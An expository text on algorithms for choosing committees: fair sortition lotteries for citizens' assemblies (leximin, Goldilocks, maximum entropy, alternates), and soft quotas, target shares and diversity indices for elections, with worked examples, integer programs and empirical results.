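A fair lottery needs only a few of the possible committees. By Carathéodory's theorem, any selection chances that a lottery can give n volunteers can be achieved with at most n committees. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, find suitable committees by column generation, a method that starts with a small linear program and adds variables only when they can improve the result. Here each variable is the probability p_K of choosing committee K.

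The linear program makes the lowest chance, t, as high as possible using only the committees found so far:

```
maximise     t
chances      sum of p_K over known committees that include i ≥ t,  for each volunteer i
total        sum of p_K over known committees = 1
             p_K ≥ 0,  for each known committee K
```

Solving it also gives each volunteer i a weight y_i, which is the multiplier for that volunteer's row, like those in the earlier certificates of optimality. Together, the weights form the dual solution. They are nonnegative and add up to 1, and no known committee has a total weight above t. Volunteers who are hard to include tend to have high weights.

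The usual integer program, with these weights in place of vote totals, then finds the feasible committee with the greatest total weight. If this committee weighs more than t, the algorithm adds it to the linear program and repeats the process. If not, t is optimal, because in any lottery the weighted average of the volunteers' chances equals the average weight of the committees, which cannot exceed t. No lottery can therefore give everyone a chance above t.

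In the example, suppose the first three known committees are {A, D}, {B, E} and {C, D}.

1. F and G are on none of them, so t = 0. The linear program can give F and G weights of 1/2 each and everyone else zero. The integer program finds {F, G}, with a weight of 1, and adds it.
2. The linear program now gives each of the four committees a probability of 25%, so t = 25%. It can give A, B, C and F weights of 1/4 each. Every feasible committee contains exactly one of these four graduates, so none weighs more than 1/4 and the process stops.

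Finding a feasible committee is NP-hard in general, so the search step is not guaranteed to be fast. Flanigan and colleagues report that the process needs few rounds in practice. Organisers can also add constraints to the integer program, for example to prevent two people from the same household from serving on the same committee.

### Raising the next-lowest chance

The lottery above gives D a 50% chance and E only 25%, although both are male non-graduates. Raising E's chance would not lower the minimum, but it would not improve the linear program's objective either.

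Flanigan and colleagues therefore use the leximin criterion, which first maximises the lowest chance, then the second-lowest, and so on. (The leximin order for committees compares their members' ranks in the same way.) A volunteer with a positive weight has exactly the minimum chance in every optimal lottery, so the algorithm can fix that volunteer's chance and then maximise the lowest chance among the other volunteers.

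In the example, this fixes A, B, C and F at 25%. G can serve only with F, so G also stays at 25%. D and E share the remaining 75% and can each have 37.5%. One such lottery picks {A, D}, {B, E} and {F, G} with probability 25% each, and {C, D} and {C, E} with probability 12.5% each.

The same method works for other measures of equality, including the Gini coefficient and the geometric mean of the chances. The weights then come from the measure's gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each volunteer's chance would improve the measure.

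### Results from ten assemblies

Flanigan and colleagues compared leximin with Legacy, a greedy procedure that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser of assemblies, had used until then. Legacy selects people one at a time, each time drawing at random from those who seem unlikely to cause a quota violation later.

The table gives the results for ten real pools. The Legacy figures are upper bounds with 99% confidence, based on repeated draws, while the leximin figures are exact.

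| Organiser | Pool | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, leximin | Leximin running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 312 | 35 | 11.2% | 0.32% | 6.7% | 20 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 0.17% | 4.0% | 9 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation | 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% | 8.6% | 6 seconds |
| Sortition Foundation | 404 | 40 | 9.9% | 0.11% | 4.7% | 46 seconds |
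| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% | 67 minutes |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% | 7 minutes |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% | 37 seconds |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 1 second |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% | 1 minute |
| Of by For | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% | 4.7% | 3 minutes |

The quotas used four to eight category systems. The running times are for a 2017 laptop. Legacy came close to leximin only for MASS LBP, whose quotas ruled out relatively few committees. Depending on the pool, between 13% and 56% of volunteers had a lower chance of selection under Legacy than anyone had under leximin.

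Under Legacy, people with several overrepresented labels had the lowest chances of selection. Even if such people volunteer more often, that cannot fully make up for the lowest chances. In the typical pool, the average chance was over 100 times the lowest one, and with acceptance rates of 2% to 5%, nobody can be 100 times as likely as the average person to accept an invitation.

By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used leximin to select more than 40 assemblies. Panelot, a free website run by the algorithms' developers, drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025, according to Flanigan and Volić. Simpler methods remain available. newDemocracy's *Stratified Random Selection Tool* lets organisers either maximise the lowest chance of selection or use a "Simple" option, which generates several feasible committees and draws one of them. newDemocracy warns that the simple option can be unfair because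 some people appear on more of those committees than others.

### Volunteers who misreport their labels

Volunteers usually report their own labels, and a false answer can greatly improve their chances of being selected. Suppose a committee of ten must have five women and five men, and also five graduates and five non-graduates. The pool has 25 female graduates, 49 female non-graduates, 26 male non-graduates and no male graduates.

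Women must fill five seats and graduates must fill five, so the committee must have as many female non-graduates as male graduates. The pool has no male graduates, so none of the 49 female non-graduates can be selected. The 26 male non-graduates share five seats, so each has a 19% chance of selection.

Suppose one of these men falsely claims to have a degree. Any committee that includes him can, and must, include one of the 49 women. Leximin therefore puts him on every committee, to give each woman the highest possible chance of selection, 1/49 or about 2%. His own chance rises from 19% to 100%.

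One alternative is to minimise the highest chance, a criterion called minimax. This discourages false answers, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

```
highest chance / average chance  +  average chance / lowest chance
```

If the man in the example serves with probability p, each of the 49 women can have a chance of p/49. The average chance is 10%, so for larger values of p the formula equals 10p + 4.9/p, which is lowest at p = 0.7.

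| Criterion | Man who claims a degree | Average for the 49 women |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 2.0% |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.4% |
| Minimax | 19% | 0.4% |

The lie still helps under Goldilocks in this small pool. Baharav and Flanigan prove a stronger guarantee for large pools in which every label combination remains common. If c of n volunteers coordinate their false answers, none of them can gain more than a constant times √c/n under Goldilocks. Under leximin the gain can be of order c/n, which stays constant as the pool grows if a fixed share of volunteers lie.

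They also tested the criteria on nine real pools. In seven of them, Goldilocks's lowest and highest chances were both within 10% of the best possible. Leximin's highest chance was up to 3.5 times the best possible. In four pools, though, the quotas forced at least one person onto every committee, so no criterion could have reduced the highest chance.

Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that people who misreport usually act alone and claim to belong to marginalised groups, especially when the claim is hard to check. Quotas on characteristics that organisers can verify are therefore safer. Inviting more people also helps, since a single volunteer is less likely to be indispensable in a larger pool.

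### Lotteries the public can check

The public cannot check that a draw was random if a computer makes it in private. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organiser, Of by For, prepare a list of 1,000 committees numbered 000 to 999, in which the same committee could appear more than once. Lottery machines then drew the three digits of the chosen committee's number at a live event. Volunteers could see their chance of selection by looking up how many of the 1,000 committees included them.

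For the seven volunteers, the leximin lottery would put {A, D}, {B, E} and {F, G} on the list 250 times each, and {C, D} and {C, E} 125 times each. Usually the probabilities are not exact multiples of 1/1,000 and need rounding. Baharav and Flanigan used a random rounding method that exactly preserves each volunteer's overall chance across both the rounding and the draw. In their real pools, the highest and lowest chances on the published list barely changed.

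An auditor can use such a list to verify each person's chance of being selected, but not to rule out a fairer lottery. To rule one out, the auditor would also need the weights from the last round and would have to solve the integer program again.

### Drawing as randomly as possible

More than one lottery can give people equal chances. In the leximin lottery above, A always serves with D and never with E, only because of the order in which the algorithm found the committees.

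*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) instead maximises the lottery's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the result is. If the quotas are the only constraints, this gives every feasible committee the same probability. Organisers can describe this lottery as repeatedly drawing k volunteers at random until a draw meets the quotas. A second version maximises entropy while aiming to give volunteers the same selection chances as leximin or Goldilocks.

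| Committee | Leximin by column generation | Same chances, maximum entropy | All committees equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 25% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| A, E | 0% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| B, D | 0% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| B, E | 25% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| C, D | 12.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| C, E | 12.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| F, G | 25% | 25% | 14.3% |

If all committees are equally likely, F and G each have only a 14.3% chance of selection, while D and E each have 42.9%. Making committees equally likely also gave some people low chances in the real data. Over 47 pools, the lowest individual chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% with leximin and 2.1% with Legacy.

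Drawing committees at random until one meets the quotas would take far too long in practice, and an integer program finds only one committee at a time. De Azevedo and Gölz therefore count feasible committees by dynamic programming. Their algorithm goes through the volunteers in order and records the number of ways to complete each partial committee. It then includes each person with a probability equal to the share of completions that contain them. When there are too many quotas to track, it leaves some out of the count and rejects any draw that violates them.

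This method worked within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real pools. The eight pools where it failed all had at least eight category systems. The version that uses leximin's selection probabilities is slower and produced results for 48 pools.

The committees from column generation were also less varied. In one test, de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one category system, such as age, and measured how often the draw met them anyway. Often, none of the few committees in the column-generation lottery met the removed quotas. The maximum-entropy version of leximin did better, so the problem came from the small number of committees rather than the goal of equal chances. De Azevedo and Gölz suspect that the committees of greatest weight tend to have below-average diversity.

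### Alternates for people who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with less education or less permanent housing dropped out more often. A committee that met every quota on the day of the draw may therefore violate several when it convenes.

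Organisers keep alternates ready, but they have to choose them before they know who will drop out. Some select a whole second committee under the same quotas. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's probability of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate 300 sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who work best on average. For a budget of m alternates, the integer program can take this form:

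```
minimise      average over scenarios s of the sum of e_gs / b_g over all labels
alternates    sum of x_i over the pool ≤ m
replacements  r_is ≤ x_i,  for each i and s
              sum of r_is over the pool ≤ number of dropouts in s,  for each s
quotas        a_g − e_gs ≤ remaining members with g + replacements with g ≤ b_g + e_gs,  for each g and s
choices       x_i, r_is = 0 or 1;  e_gs ≥ 0
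```

Here x_i equals 1 if volunteer i becomes an alternate, r_is equals 1 if i replaces someone in scenario s, and e_gs is the number of people by which the committee misses the quota for label g in that scenario. The program selects one set of alternates for all scenarios but can use them differently in each.

In simulations for three American assemblies, with known dropout probabilities, a set of alternates half the size of the assembly did as well as replacements chosen from the entire pool after the dropouts. With the dropouts that actually occurred, the method did best in one assembly, while a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did best in the other two, one of which had only one dropout. Assos and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to poor estimates of the dropout probabilities, because they had little consistent data.

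How much such errors matter depends on how violations are measured. If the goal is only to maximise the probability of meeting every quota, a tiny error in the estimates can lead to a nearly useless set of alternates. The program above instead measures how far each quota is missed, and Assos and colleagues prove for a slightly simplified version that the harm grows at most in proportion to the error.

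However, the program chooses the alternates without a lottery. It may favour people from groups with low dropout rates, and a volunteer who can predict its choice may gain by misreporting. Assos and colleagues suggest drawing at random among several good sets of alternates, but leave the method to future work.

### Do quotas undermine the equal draw?

The sociologist Fredrik Engelstad called equal chances the strongest normative argument for sortition. Quotas almost always make volunteers' chances unequal, so they seem to remove the main reason for using a lottery.

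One reply is that the inequality begins before the draw. Suppose organisers invite 5,000 graduates and 5,000 non-graduates, and 300 graduates and 100 non-graduates accept. If 40 seats are filled at random from these volunteers, each volunteer has a 10% chance, but graduates get about 30 of the seats. If 20 seats are reserved for each group, a graduate volunteer has a 6.7% chance and a non-graduate volunteer 20%. But each group now gets 20 seats for 5,000 invitations, so the average chance per person invited is 0.4% in both groups. The quotas make chances less equal among volunteers but more equal between graduates and non-graduates in the population.

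This equality holds only for group averages. The 100 non-graduates who accepted may differ from the 4,900 who did not, and quotas on education cannot correct for that. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the work of Flanigan and colleagues, makes a similar criticism by describing quotas as "supposedly" compensating for an unrepresentative pool.

In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), four of the five researchers had earlier tried to give everyone in the population an equal chance of selection. That requires estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation, so that someone half as likely to accept can have twice the chance in the draw. Flanigan and colleagues later acknowledged that the model's assumptions do not match current practice.

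If everyone invited took part, proportional quotas would not conflict with equal chances. With 99 seats, women's proportional share might be 50.66, which the organisers could round to 51 with a probability of 66% and to 50 otherwise. *No Stratification Without Representation* (Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia, 2019) proves that dividing the seats among separate groups in this way cannot make the representation of any other group noticeably less reliable. Representation often becomes more reliable, because many opinions and characteristics are related to those that define the separate groups.

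A draw without quotas also has risks. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) cites Engelstad's warning that sortition can occasionally have disastrous results, and notes that a uniform draw has some chance of selecting the worst possible committee. Quotas rule out committees that are unrepresentative in the ways the organisers anticipated.

The organisers still have to decide which characteristics the quotas should cover. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) reports two British surveys in which 1,151 and 576 respondents repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical people would represent them better. The profiles included the usual labels, such as age and region, along with party affiliation or concern about climate change. Such surveys can reveal characteristics that the public cares about but the quotas omit. However, each extra quota may reduce the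 highest minimum chance of selection that the lottery can guarantee every volunteer.

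## Targets and diversity measures in place of fixed quotas

A committee either meets a fixed quota or fails it. Sometimes no committee meets all the quotas, and Monthey was one withdrawal away from this. Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik (2026) argue in *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections* that when there are many labels, it seems impossible to set meaningful limits without reducing voters' satisfaction in unpredictable ways.

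An organisation can instead treat its quotas as goals and choose the committee that comes closest to meeting them, or the most diverse committee that keeps most of the votes.

### Penalties for missing a quota

An integer program can allow a committee to miss a quota with a penalty. For each label g, let s_g be the number of members by which the committee falls short of the lower limit and e_g the number by which it exceeds the upper limit. The program subtracts p_g votes from the committee's total for each missing or extra member.

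```
maximise     sum of w_c x_c over all candidates − sum of p_g (s_g + e_g) over all labels
size         sum of x_c over all candidates = k
quotas       a_g − s_g ≤ sum of x_c over candidates with label g ≤ b_g + e_g,  for each g
choices      x_c = 0 or 1;  s_g, e_g ≥ 0
```

The program for choosing alternates used the same device. Every committee of the right size is now permitted, so the program always has a solution. The new variables do not have to be restricted to whole numbers, because they take whole values whenever the x_c and the limits are whole. With two nested systems, the LP relaxation still has a whole-number optimum, since each new variable appears in only one row, with a coefficient of 1 or −1.

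The earlier example of conflicting quotas shows how the penalties work. Three seats had to include two women, two juniors and one of A and B, which is impossible. For each total shortfall, the table gives the most popular committee and its votes minus the same penalty for each missing member.

| Members short | Best committee | Votes | With a penalty of 10 | With a penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
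| 3 | A, B, C | 135 | **105** | 90 |
| 2 | A, C, D | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | A, C, E | 110 | 100 | **95** |

A, B and C win if the penalty is below 12.5 votes, and A, C and E win if it is higher. No single penalty elects the compromise A, C and D. An organisation that wants the best committee with at most two members missing should therefore add a constraint that the shortfalls total no more than 2.

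A penalty larger than any committee's vote total makes the program minimise the shortfall first and use votes only to choose among the committees with the smallest shortfall. Penalties can also differ between labels or increase with each additional missing member.

### Target shares

*Multi-Attribute Proportional Representation* (Lang and Skowron, 2015) drops the limits and gives each label a target share of the committee. The best committee is the one whose shares are closest to the targets. The targets can come from a law, an organisation's rules, or a vote on labels. If 13 of 20 voters prefer a young member and 7 an older one, the targets are 65% and 35%.

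In the second case, people vote only on the kinds of members they want, which can be easier than judging every candidate. Heller and Meir (2026), in *Multi-Attribute Committee Selection*, give the example of New York City's participatory budget for 2022–2023, which funded 46 of 180 projects. Voters could have stated preferences on a few characteristics, such as a project's field and the people it serves. But the basic model then has no measure of support for individual candidates, so it cannot distinguish two candidates with the same labels.

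Lang and Skowron illustrate their model with a university department that is forming a recruiting committee from ten people.

| Name | Gender | Research area | Seniority | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | woman | A | junior | local |
| Bob | man | A | junior | external |
| Charlie | man | A | senior | local |
| Donna | woman | B | senior | external |
| Ernest | man | A | senior | local |
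| George | man | A | senior | external |
| Helena | woman | B | senior | external |
| John | man | B | junior | external |
| Kevin | man | C | junior | external |
| Laura | woman | C | junior | local |

The department wants 50% women, 30% juniors, 30% local members, and 55%, 25% and 20% from research areas A, B and C. With four seats, it might round these targets to two women, one junior, one local member, and two, one and one from the areas. No committee meets all of these. The only candidates from area C are juniors, so the other three members must be senior. The senior candidates from area A are all men, and at least one of the two chosen must be local. To have two women, the committee also needs Laura, who is local, so it has at least two local members instead of one.

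Lang and Skowron consider three ways to measure the distance from the targets. The first adds up the deviations for all labels, the second adds up the largest deviation in each category system, and the third takes the largest deviation overall. The table compares three committees by the first and third measures.

| Committee | Women | Areas A, B, C | Juniors | Local | Sum of deviations | Largest deviation |
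|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | 55%, 25%, 20% | 30% | 30% | | |
| Charlie, Donna, George, Kevin | 25% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Ann, Charlie, Donna, George | 50% | 75%, 25%, 0% | 25% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Charlie, Donna, George, Laura | 50% | 50%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 50% | **0.6** | **0.20** |

Replacing Kevin with Laura in the first committee lowers the sum of deviations from 0.8 to 0.6, the lowest any committee can achieve. The paper incorrectly names the first committee as the best by this measure.

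The sum of deviations can be expressed in the following integer program, where t_g is the target share for label g and d_g is the deviation from that target.

```
minimise     sum of d_g over all labels
size         sum of x_c over all candidates = k
targets      d_g ≥ (sum of x_c over candidates with label g) / k − t_g,  for each g
             d_g ≥ t_g − (sum of x_c over candidates with label g) / k,  for each g
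choices      x_c = 0 or 1
```

To minimise the largest deviation, one variable d replaces all the d_g. An organisation that also has vote totals can solve the program once to find the smallest possible deviation, then maximise votes among the committees that achieve it.

### When labels come in fixed combinations

With one category system and enough candidates for each label, all three measures give the same result as the Hamilton method from Brams's example. With several systems, the first two measures still give the Hamilton result if the pool has at least k candidates for each combination of labels. One can then apply the Hamilton method to each system separately and pick candidates with the required combinations. The resulting committees also minimize the largest deviation, but other committees may do so too.

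Real pools rarely have so many candidates, and the results for smaller pools can look strange. Suppose three seats have targets of 65% seniors, 35% juniors and 100% women, but the pool consists of three junior women and three senior men. Lang and Skowron use a case of this kind to show that juniors can get at least two of the three seats although their target is lower than the seniors' target. Two women and one man have the same sum of deviations from the targets as three women.

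The choice of measure can also change which committee is elected. In another of their examples, a two-seat committee has a target of 100% for one label in each of three systems. Two candidates carry only the first label, and two carry only the other two. Minimising the sum of the deviations elects the second pair, which misses the first target entirely. Minimising the largest deviation elects one candidate from each pair, which misses every target by 50 percentage points.

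Raising a label's target can reduce the number of committee members with that label, because a completely different committee may become optimal. Lang and Skowron prove that this cannot happen when the rule minimises the sum of deviations and the label's category system has only two labels.

### How hard it is to come close

Deciding whether a committee can match every target exactly is NP-complete. Lang and Skowron prove this by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, with one candidate for each set and one category system for each element. Each category system has two labels, "contains this element" and "does not". The target share for each "contains" label is 1/k, where k is the committee size, so exactly one of the k chosen sets must contain each element.

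They also state that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of category systems is fixed. The number of labels must be fixed as well, because the proof by three-dimensional matching in an earlier section uses only three systems, and its quota of one member per label is the same as a target of 1/k.

Approximation algorithms for this problem usually have an additive guarantee, which limits how far a committee's deviation from the targets can exceed the smallest possible deviation. A ratio is no use here because a committee that matches the targets perfectly has a deviation of zero, so an algorithm that guaranteed a fixed multiple of the smallest deviation would have to find a perfect committee whenever one existed.

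Lang and Skowron's algorithm starts with k random candidates and repeatedly replaces up to ℓ members if doing so reduces the deviation, stopping when no such exchange helps. A larger ℓ makes the algorithm slower but can improve its guarantee. According to Heller and Meir, the guarantee for the sum of deviations is of order d, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of category systems. This is weak because no committee's sum can exceed 2d.

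Heller and Meir instead solve the relaxation, which allows fractional members, and round the solution at random. The rounding keeps the committee's size exact and selects each candidate with probability equal to their fractional value. They repeat it and keep the best result. With high probability, the additional deviation is at most of order d/√k, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the committee's size roughly halves the bound. This is the first result to show that larger committees allow better approximations in this model.

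The method also works with the L_p norm of the deviations, which is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. A higher p puts more weight on the largest deviations. The relaxation is a linear program for p = 1 and a conic program, a more general kind of convex optimisation problem, for higher p.

| Measure | Earlier guarantee | New guarantee | What no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, unless P = NP |
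|---|---|---|---|
| L₁, the sum of deviations | d | d/√k | d^β for any β < 1, times some constant |
| L_p with p > 1 | none | d^(1/p)/√k | d^β for any β < 1/p, times some constant |

The last column can be reconciled with the new guarantees because the hard cases in the proof have small committees and very many category systems. Heller and Meir conjecture that the best possible guarantee is of order d^(1/p)/k.

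Lang and Skowron turned to approximation because they considered integer programs infeasible for large instances. For a committee of 20 with a handful of category systems, a solver is still the natural first choice, because an approximation error of order d/√k could amount to several seats.

### Near-duplicate categories

A rule that minimises deviations can be manipulated, because a category that appears twice counts twice. Heller and Meir give the example of a conference that elects four board members, with targets for gender (50% each), research area (70% machine learning, 30% social choice) and faculty (70% computer science, 30% economics). The machine learning researchers are in computer science and the social choice researchers are in economics, so the last two categories carry the same information.

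Under the L₂ measure, the winners are candidates 1, 2, 6 and 7, or 1, 2, 6 and 8. If the organisers remove either the research area or the faculty category, the winners are 1, 2, 7 and 8. A lobbyist who helps to choose the categories could change who wins by adding one that seems harmless.

The targets show how such a change can happen. Compare a board that has two women and two people in machine learning with one that has one woman and three people in machine learning. L₂ ranks them by the sum of squared deviations. (The table counts one label per category, since the deviation for the other is the same.)

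| Board | Gender | Research area | Sum with area only | Sum with area and faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two women, two in machine learning | 0 | 0.20² = 0.0400 | **0.0400** | 0.0800 |
| One woman, three in machine learning | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.0650 | **0.0675** |

Adding the faculty category makes the less gender-balanced board the winner.

Organisers could delete exact duplicate categories by hand, but near-duplicates cause almost the same problem, and any cut-off for deleting them would be arbitrary. Heller and Meir propose a version of L₂ that gives categories less weight the more correlated they are. It gives the same result as L₂ when the categories are uncorrelated, and it ignores exact duplicates. Whether other L_p measures have such a version is an open question.

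Counting exactly the same group under two categories distorts penalties for missed quotas but not fixed quotas. If the economists and the members of the economics faculty are the same people, requiring two from each group excludes no more committees than requiring two economists. With penalties, a committee that is one economist short is penalized twice for the same missing person.

### A fast rule for minimum quotas

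In *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, Aziz (2018) proposes a rule that takes a ranking of the candidates and a minimum for each label, and uses neither penalties nor optimisation. Candidates may carry any number of labels.

- **Type optimality:** no exchange of one member for one outsider reduces the shortfall for some label without causing or increasing a shortfall for another.
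- **Justified envy-freeness:** an outsider who ranks above a member has no justified claim to that member's seat. The claim is justified if every label that the member has and the outsider lacks would still meet its minimum after the exchange.

The top k candidates always satisfy the second property, even if they miss every quota, so that property is useful only together with the first. The best committee that meets all the minimums has both properties.

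The algorithm works in four stages:

1. While some label is below its minimum and seats remain, add the highest-ranked available candidate with that label.
2. Fill any remaining seats with the highest-ranked candidates.
3. Make single exchanges that improve the committee's labels in the sense of type optimality, until none is left.
4. Give seats to outsiders with justified claims, until none is left.

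The last stage cannot undo the third, because it never takes a label below its minimum or increases an existing shortfall. Aziz gives a running time of O(|C|²), but this is based on the number of exchanges and leaves out the time needed to find them. *Committee Elections with Candidate Attribute Constraints* (2024) describes the algorithm as cubic. The algorithm is fast either way, and people could run it by hand in a small election.

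The two properties do not determine a unique winner. In the case with conflicting quotas, suppose the algorithm first considers the quotas for women and juniors. It elects C, D and E, who have 90 votes in total, and leaves out both A and B. If it starts with the quota for A and B, it can choose A, D and C in turn and then replace D with E, which gives a committee with 110 votes. Both committees fall one member short of the quotas and satisfy both properties, but the program with penalties would find only the second. An organisation using this rule therefore needs to fix the order of the labels in advance, which Aziz allows for.

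Type optimality also covers only single exchanges, so a committee can satisfy it even when exchanging two members at once would meet more quotas. Aziz notes that checking for such larger improvements is NP-complete.

### Measuring diversity with an index

Böhm and colleagues use no quotas or targets. They maximise a diversity index, a single number that measures how varied the committee is, subject to a lower limit that protects the voters. Three of their four indices come from ecology, where they measure species diversity. Each candidate has exactly one label. Let n_g be the number of committee members with label g, and p_g = n_g/k their share.

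- **Richness** is the number of labels that appear on the committee.
- **The Simpson index** is −Σ p_g². The sum is the probability that two members drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, have the same label.
- **Shannon entropy** is −Σ p_g log p_g over the labels that appear. It measures how uncertain the label of a randomly drawn member is.
- **The lexicographic counting index**, which is new, first compares how many labels appear at least once, then how many appear at least twice, and so on.

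The table compares three ways to choose ten projects from health, education and sport. It gives the number of projects per field in descending order, with the most diverse committee under each index in bold.

| Committee | Projects per field | Richness | Simpson | Shannon | Lexicographic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 3, 3 | **3** | **−0.34** | **1.09** | **1** |
| Second | 8, 1, 1 | **3** | −0.66 | 0.64 | 2 |
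| Third | 5, 5, 0 | 2 | −0.50 | 0.69 | 3 |

The first committee ranks first or ties for first under every index. The indices rank the other two differently because the second covers all three fields and the third is more evenly split. Covering every field may matter most for an interdisciplinary team, where one expert can fill a gap. For committees of up to five members, the Simpson, Shannon and lexicographic indices always rank any two committees in the same order.

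Böhm and colleagues designed the new index to be easy to explain. To compare two committees, one counts the labels that appear zero times in each, then those that appear once, and so on until the counts differ. The committee with fewer labels at that point is more diverse. Here the second committee has no missing field and the third has one, so the second is more diverse. Comparing committees with the Simpson or Shannon index can require almost all the counts. Böhm and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that always ranks a committee with more labels higher and can be explained by a single comparison of this kind.

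Maximising the Simpson index means getting as close as possible to a target share of 1/m for each of m labels, because the sum of squared deviations from that target is Σ p_g² − 1/m, where p_g is the share of the committee with label g. A label carried by 2% of an organisation's members therefore gets the same target as one carried by 60%. The other indices also treat all labels alike. Böhm and colleagues suggest giving labels different weights, and their first results favour an adapted Simpson index.

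Allowing only one label per candidate is a more serious limitation for elections. To include both gender and region, organisers must treat each combination of the two as a separate label. Four men from four regions then have four different labels, so this committee gets the highest possible diversity score on all four indices.

### Finding the most diverse committee

A simple procedure maximises the four indices when there is no condition on votes. At each step, it adds a candidate whose label is the rarest on the committee so far, among the labels that still have unselected candidates.

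Böhm and colleagues propose two conditions to protect voters. The first is a minimum total score for the committee, which suits an airline that uses records of what passengers have watched to choose films. The second guarantees each voter a minimum number of winners they approve, which suits university departments choosing joint outreach programmes that affect them directly.

Either condition can be expressed in an integer program. For the Simpson index, the i-th member with the same label raises the sum of squared counts by i² − (i − 1)² = 2i − 1. The variable y_gi represents the i-th member with label g.

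```
minimise     sum of (2i − 1) y_gi over all labels g and i = 1, …, k
size         sum of x_c over all candidates = k
labels       sum of y_gi over all i = sum of x_c over candidates with label g,  for each g
choices      x_c = 0 or 1;  0 ≤ y_gi ≤ 1

and either
score        sum of w_c x_c over all candidates ≥ β
or
voters       sum of x_c over candidates v approves ≥ h_v,  for each voter v
```

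The costs increase with i, so the solver uses the variables for each label in the right order.

When the committee must have a minimum total of approval votes, polynomial-time algorithms exist for richness, Simpson and the lexicographic index, and also for Shannon entropy, assuming that computing with logarithms is fast. For Simpson and Shannon, the problem reduces to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Dynamic programming solves this quickly here because approval totals are not large.

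Guarantees for individual voters make the problem NP-hard, even if every candidate has a different label and diversity is therefore irrelevant. Even finding a committee in which every voter approves at least one member is NP-hard. Requiring a minimum score under Chamberlin–Courant or Proportional Approval Voting also makes the problem NP-hard, since finding a high-scoring committee is hard under those rules.

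### How much diversity a 10% loss of votes buys

Böhm and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on data from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public projects. They labelled each project by its category, by the people it serves or by both together, so one vote could produce up to three test elections. They added seven elections from approval-voting data on the 2002 French presidential race, with gender and political leaning combined into one label. For committees of ten, this gave 687 elections. The researchers ignored the projects' costs.

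They computed the winners under the usual voting rules with abcvoting, a Python voting library, and then looked for the most diverse committee when voters give up a little. The table shows average diversity as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Committee | Richness | Simpson | Shannon | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 76% | 66% | 80% | 77% |
| Most diverse with at least 90% of the highest approval total | 91% | 85% | 93% | 92% |
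| Most diverse with at least 80% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Most diverse if no voter loses more than one approved winner | 86% | 78% | 88% | 86% |
| Chamberlin–Courant | 81% | 71% | 84% | 82% |

Giving up 10% of the approvals raised diversity by 13 to 19 percentage points, and giving up another 10% added only 3 to 7. Under the lexicographic index, the share of elections that reached the highest possible diversity rose from 14% to 54% with the first 10%, and to 73% with the second. In about 3% of elections, even giving up half of the approvals was not enough to reach it.

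Using an index only to break ties would seldom have helped under approval voting, because just 5% of the elections had a tie. Chamberlin–Courant had several winning committees in about 30% of elections, and their diversity differed in about 20%.

These results suggest that large gains in diversity often require only a small loss in total approvals, but they concern projects rather than people. A 10% loss may also fall mostly on one group of voters. The guarantee for individual voters limits this, and diversity still rose by 8 to 12 points with it in place.

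### Choosing between quotas, targets and indices

Bredereck and colleagues describe a diversity rule as, in principle, any test that accepts or rejects a committee. Such a test has clear advantages when a committee must answer to a law or to its members. For example, several European countries require a minimum percentage of women on corporate boards, and anyone can check compliance by counting. With targets or a diversity index, a group without a seat can't show that a rule was broken, because the committee may still be the closest to the targets or the most diverse one available. Proving that it is requires a solver or a certificate of optimality.

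Quotas guarantee the committee's make-up, but their effect on voters is unpredictable because the loss of votes is unknown until the count. Requiring a minimum score of 90% limits that loss to 10%, though the make-up is then unknown. An organisation should choose between them according to whether the labels represent people with a claim to seats or just variety that everyone enjoys. An index seems better than 30 quotas for a catalogue of films with 30 genres. But an index that treats four men from four regions as perfectly diverse is a poor substitute for a gender quota on a governing board.

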